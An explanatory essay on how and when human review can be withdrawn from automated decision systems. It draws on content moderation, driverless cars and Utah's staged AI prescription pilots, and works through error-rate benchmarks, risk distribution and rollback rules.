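Before letting software decide alone, a company or regulator has to compare it with something, and whether the software seems good enough often depends on the comparison chosen. In an earlier example, a platform's software misjudged 5% of posts and its reviewers misjudged 10%, but together they misjudged only 1.9%. Suppose a specialist with time to look up the context would misjudge 3%.

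| Standard | Error rate to beat | Does the software pass? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | 10% | Yes | The average includes careless people |
| Better than a careful and competent person | 3% | No | Few records of such people's error rates exist |
| Better than the available team of people and software | 1.9% | No | Neglecting the reviewers makes it easier to pass |
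| Good enough in every group and language | Set separately for each | Unknown | Every group needs its own sample |

Waymo's cars clearly meet the standard of the average driver on injury crashes. Britain's law aims for the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is closer to what most passengers would expect of a taxi driver.

Comparing the system with the existing review team is most relevant to withdrawing review, because the platform gives up that team. But the bar then depends on how good a team the company has paid for. A platform with no Amharic-speaking reviewers could automate Amharic moderation with almost any model that was better than nothing, while the same model would have to beat a well-staffed team in English. This standard therefore permits the weakest systems where moderation is already worst. A fairer standard would compare the system with the team the company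 could reasonably afford.

Testing every language separately can fail software that is as accurate as the reviewers. If the software exactly matches them in all 24 official EU languages, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it to be worse, there is a 71% chance that it fails in at least one language. A platform therefore needs to decide in advance how much worse the software may be, and check enough posts in each language to detect a difference of that size. The test labels may also be poor. EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and biased labels in data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few people who speak those languages.

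### Slightly safer now or nearly perfect later

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect cars. They compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

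Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions explored over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows where such savings come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads if humans did all the driving. Automated cars start 10% safer than human drivers and improve by four percentage points a year, so they are 90% safer in year 21. From the year of release, their share of all driving grows by two percentage points a year.

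| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer, with yearly improvement | 286,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, with no improvement afterwards | 37,000 |
| Wait until the cars are 90% safer | 40,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, ban after five years, release again in year 22 | 35,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from having many cars on the road once they are very safe. The initial 10% contributes little, and if the cars never improved, early release would save slightly fewer lives than waiting. A backlash could also reverse the result. In the last row, five years of early driving save about 2,500 lives, but the ban delays the much safer cars by one year compared with waiting, which leads to about 7,200 more deaths. Kalra and Groves' case for early release is therefore strongest when companies keep improving their cars and the public tolerates the crashes in the meantime.

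The model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer, which is hard to establish. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, cars that were 10% safer would have to drive about 92 million miles before the expected difference, 312 crashes instead of 347, was large enough to rule out chance. Cars that were 75% safer would need only about 2 million miles, with two expected crashes instead of eight. A more lenient standard therefore takes more driving to verify. A regulator that accepts cars at 10% safer has to rely on simulations and supervised tests, or let the cars drive before it knows whether they meet the standard.

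Waymo mostly no longer faces this dilemma. Its injury crash rate is 82% below the benchmark, which would meet the 75% standard but not the 90% one. New operators with short records still face it.

### Who bears the new risk

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it calls a positive balance of risks. If that condition is met, the commission says, the remaining unavoidable risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. It adds that introducing safer systems may be an ethical duty, but it objects to forcing people to use them.

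The commission's standard for total harm is no stricter than Kalra and Groves' 10%. Unlike a simple count of lives, however, the commission also considers who gets hurt. Under its ninth rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved, and nobody may offset one victim against another.

Suppose human drivers kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians, and automated cars covering the same distance kill 50 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 10%, but a third more pedestrians die. The occupants chose the car and are safer in it. Pedestrians, who did not choose it, can reasonably object to being put at greater risk for other people's safety.

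The commission considers a similar problem, how to program a car for an unavoidable crash. It thinks minimising the number of victims could be acceptable if the program reduced the risk to "every single road user in equal measure". It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everybody's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be. The members could not agree on every such case and recommended further study.

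Applying the same idea to licensing seems reasonable, but "equal measure" is too strict. Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers do, and rejecting them because pedestrians gain the most would be perverse. A better condition is that no group's risk should rise, which Waymo's figures satisfy for these three groups. The groups could also be neighbourhoods, since a fleet that tests its newest software in one district exposes residents there to more risk than people elsewhere, even if everybody benefits from the finished version.

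### How much safer the public wants driverless cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want far more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents accepted self-driving cars as readily as human-driven ones only when the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for about one-hundredth of the current risk.

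*How safe is safe enough?* (2021), by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, reports three studies, with a total of 4,566 people, of why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One reason was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs well. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is slightly better than the average driver seems to them worse than driving themselves. Both attitudes proved hard to change.

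People who think this way may be right. Most drivers can have a lower crash rate than the average, though not than the median, if a minority cause a large share of the crashes. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all crashes in almost none of the miles, a car 10% safer than average would be 80% more dangerous than the remaining drivers. Those drivers would gain from switching only if the car were more than 50% safer than average. It makes sense for them to demand a large margin for themselves, even though a car 10% safer than average would save lives if it replaced a cross-section of all driving.

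People's survey answers about a hypothetical car are also a poor guide to what they do when one arrives. Plenty of people already ride in Waymo's cars, although they are presumably less wary than the general public. Being four to five times as safe means reducing risk by 75–80%, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger than that. No operator could soon demonstrate a 99% reduction, and a regulator that required one would keep the cars off the road for decades.

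### High confidence or the right mistakes

Moderation has no equivalent of the 10% standard. The closest is the Santa Clara Principles' requirement of "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of automated processes, quoted in EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), but it includes no number. The requirement applies whether or not people also review the decisions, so a company can't meet it just by adding a reviewer to a bad classifier. Quality could also cover more than accuracy, such as whether the user gets a clear reason and a working appeal.

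EFF itself goes further, arguing that software should flag and rank posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. It also wants regular bias audits, especially for smaller languages and conflict zones. If EFF wants a human decision on every removal, the cost would be modest for posts, although cost is the usual objection. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Checking each for 30 seconds would take about 198,000 hours, the work of some 215 full-time reviewers, and cost $4 million in wages at $20 an hour. Stronger objections are that reviewers who hurriedly approve mostly correct decisions may catch few mistakes, and that some of the material is better left unseen.

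In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that a platform deciding millions of cases will always make mistakes, so it must choose which kind to make more often. Douek says the platform should weigh the interests on each side and defend its choice openly. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) extends the argument to regulation. In it, Douek writes that lawmakers have put too much faith in court-like review of individual posts and should look at how companies design and supervise the whole system.

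A platform might wrongly remove 1,000 posts and miss 100 threats at one threshold, and wrongly remove 300 posts and miss 250 threats at a higher one. A board that hears an appeal from one of the 1,000 users can restore the post, but it cannot tell from that case whether 700 fewer wrong removals are worth 150 more missed threats. Someone has to compare the totals and make that judgement about the threshold.

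Douek's approach is right for deciding whether to withdraw reviewers, because that decision affects thousands of future cases. But it requires error rates that outsiders can trust, and the figures platforms publish under European law often aren't comparable. An acceptable error rate also doesn't help someone who has wrongly lost an account, so a platform that meets a systemic standard still owes that person an appeal. EFF and Douek disagree less than they seem to about what companies should publish, but EFF would keep people in the process even where the figures showed that software performed better.

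### Withdrawing people in stages

A company doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. It can remove people gradually and collect evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Who makes the decision that counts | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A person, while the software decides silently | How often the two disagree |
| Approval of every case | A person, who sees the software's proposal | Which proposals people reject |
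| Review afterwards | The software, with a person checking each case later | Mistakes that have already had some effect |
| Sampling | The software, with a person checking some cases | Whether the error rate is changing |

Shadow running gives the cleanest comparison because the software's answer can't influence the reviewer. Once reviewers see the software's proposals, automation bias can make them agree with it more often even if it hasn't improved. A company that skips shadow running and starts by having reviewers approve proposals therefore loses evidence it can't easily recover.

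The sequence suits moderation, because a stored post stays the same however often somebody judges it, but it fits driving badly. A company can run its software in the background while a person drives, but once the software would have braked and the person didn't, the rest of the scene no longer shows what the software would have faced. Nobody can approve each steering movement either. The nearest equivalent is a safety driver, who hides some of the software's mistakes by preventing them. Driverless car companies therefore limit the early stages by place, weather and fleet size.

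### Utah's acne prescriptions

Medicine is a clearer example of the staged withdrawal of human review than content moderation or driving. In October 2026, Utah allowed software from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The software uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose among pre-approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, minors or pregnant women. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

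- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
- The software then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them daily. This stage covers 500 patients by ASCO's account, or runs up to the 500th patient by Bruce's.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out general conditions for such pilots, which don't entirely match Nolla's. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To move on, the software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the cases it has to refuse, across hundreds of cases. Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions, but monthly rather than weekly.

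A company that misses a benchmark can't move to the next stage simply by waiting. The office also says it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm is to undo. Acne cream is a sensible place to start because a wrong answer would do relatively little harm, and that harm would be relatively easy to undo.

### What 100 clean cases can show

If the doctors find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a mistake, the bound is about 0.6%. In a service with 100,000 patients, a 3% error rate would mean about 3,000 mistakes, and a 0.6% rate about 600.

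These bounds hold only if the doctors notice every mistake. If they catch only 60%, 100 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 5%, and 500 with up to 1%. The reviewer in the earlier example, who also caught 60% of mistakes, did more harm than good once the software's error rate fell below about 3.2%. It would take about 160 clean cases to be confident that the software had reached that point. By this measure, 100 patients are slightly too few to justify ending prior approval and 500 are plenty, but both are far too few when a mistake could seriously injure someone.

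The 95% agreement benchmark is less strict than requiring a clean record. Software that matched the doctors in exactly 95 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Software with a true rate of 8% would still pass nearly one time in five. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases there were and what the clinicians saw first. Utah has good reason to set a separate rule for hard stops, because missing a pregnancy is an error, while some disagreements about acne are matters of taste.

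Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, covers repeat prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The draft names several benchmarks, such as doctors' agreement with the software, but sets no numbers for them.

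The original plan counted all medicines together. A class that made up 2% of requests would have had about five cases in the first stage, which is almost no evidence. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes in the original list, the number of prescriptions needing prior approval rises to 2,250. Platforms could use the same rule for languages, so that a good record in English would not end human review in Slovenian.

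Doctronic's early results show why the first stage matters. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is below the 95% agreement rate set in the state's current conditions. The doctors work for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

Doctors and campaigners have objected to the whole approach. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that the state hadn't consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has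 a working group that discusses new proposals with the state. The warning about outdated treatment is a good one, because reviewers who check only whether each renewal was correct can miss that the patient needed something else.

The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is accurate but not a decisive objection, because continuous review protects patients only if the doctors catch mistakes, and they are likely to catch a smaller share as mistakes get rarer. The objection is stronger when a pilot ends prior approval after a fixed number of patients, whatever the results.

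Responsibility is less clear than the stages suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sensibly bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But the office's general rules also put every prescription under a human doctor's licence, even those no doctor sees beforehand. That doctor could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions about federal law, which Utah can't waive, including whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

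### When to step back

Withdrawing review in stages is safe only if a company can reverse a step. In Utah, a severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Either one also pauses the software's independent decisions and returns the service to full human review.

A rule that restores human review after any severe event will be triggered more often in a larger service. If one case in 100,000 leads to a severe event, a pilot with 500 patients will almost certainly never trigger the rule. A national service with a million cases a month would trigger it about ten times a month, even if the service were safer than the doctors it had replaced. Large services therefore also need a rule based on error rates. Suppose a platform accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 200 random decisions a week, so it expects two mistakes. If it restores human review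 whenever it finds six or more, it will have a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rises to 4%, it has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week.

Reviewers find errors much more slowly when they check a small sample. A service that issues 200 prescriptions a week and reviews 10% of them checks 20. If the software's error rate rises to 2%, the reviewers have a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake in a given week. On average they take three weeks to find one, and by then the software has made about 12.

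A company should also return to an earlier stage of review when it updates the software, since the old version's record provides little information about faults that the update introduces. Repeating every stage for every small update would be impractical, but the company can run the new version on recent cases without acting on its decisions, then look closely at those where the two versions disagree.

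Returning to human review also requires enough reviewers. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per post can decide 960 posts in an eight-hour shift, so a platform that has automated a million decisions a day would need about 1,040 reviewers the next day to approve every case again. A company that has let most of its reviewers go can still return to an older version of the software, but it can stop automating a language or type of content only if it has kept enough people trained for that work.
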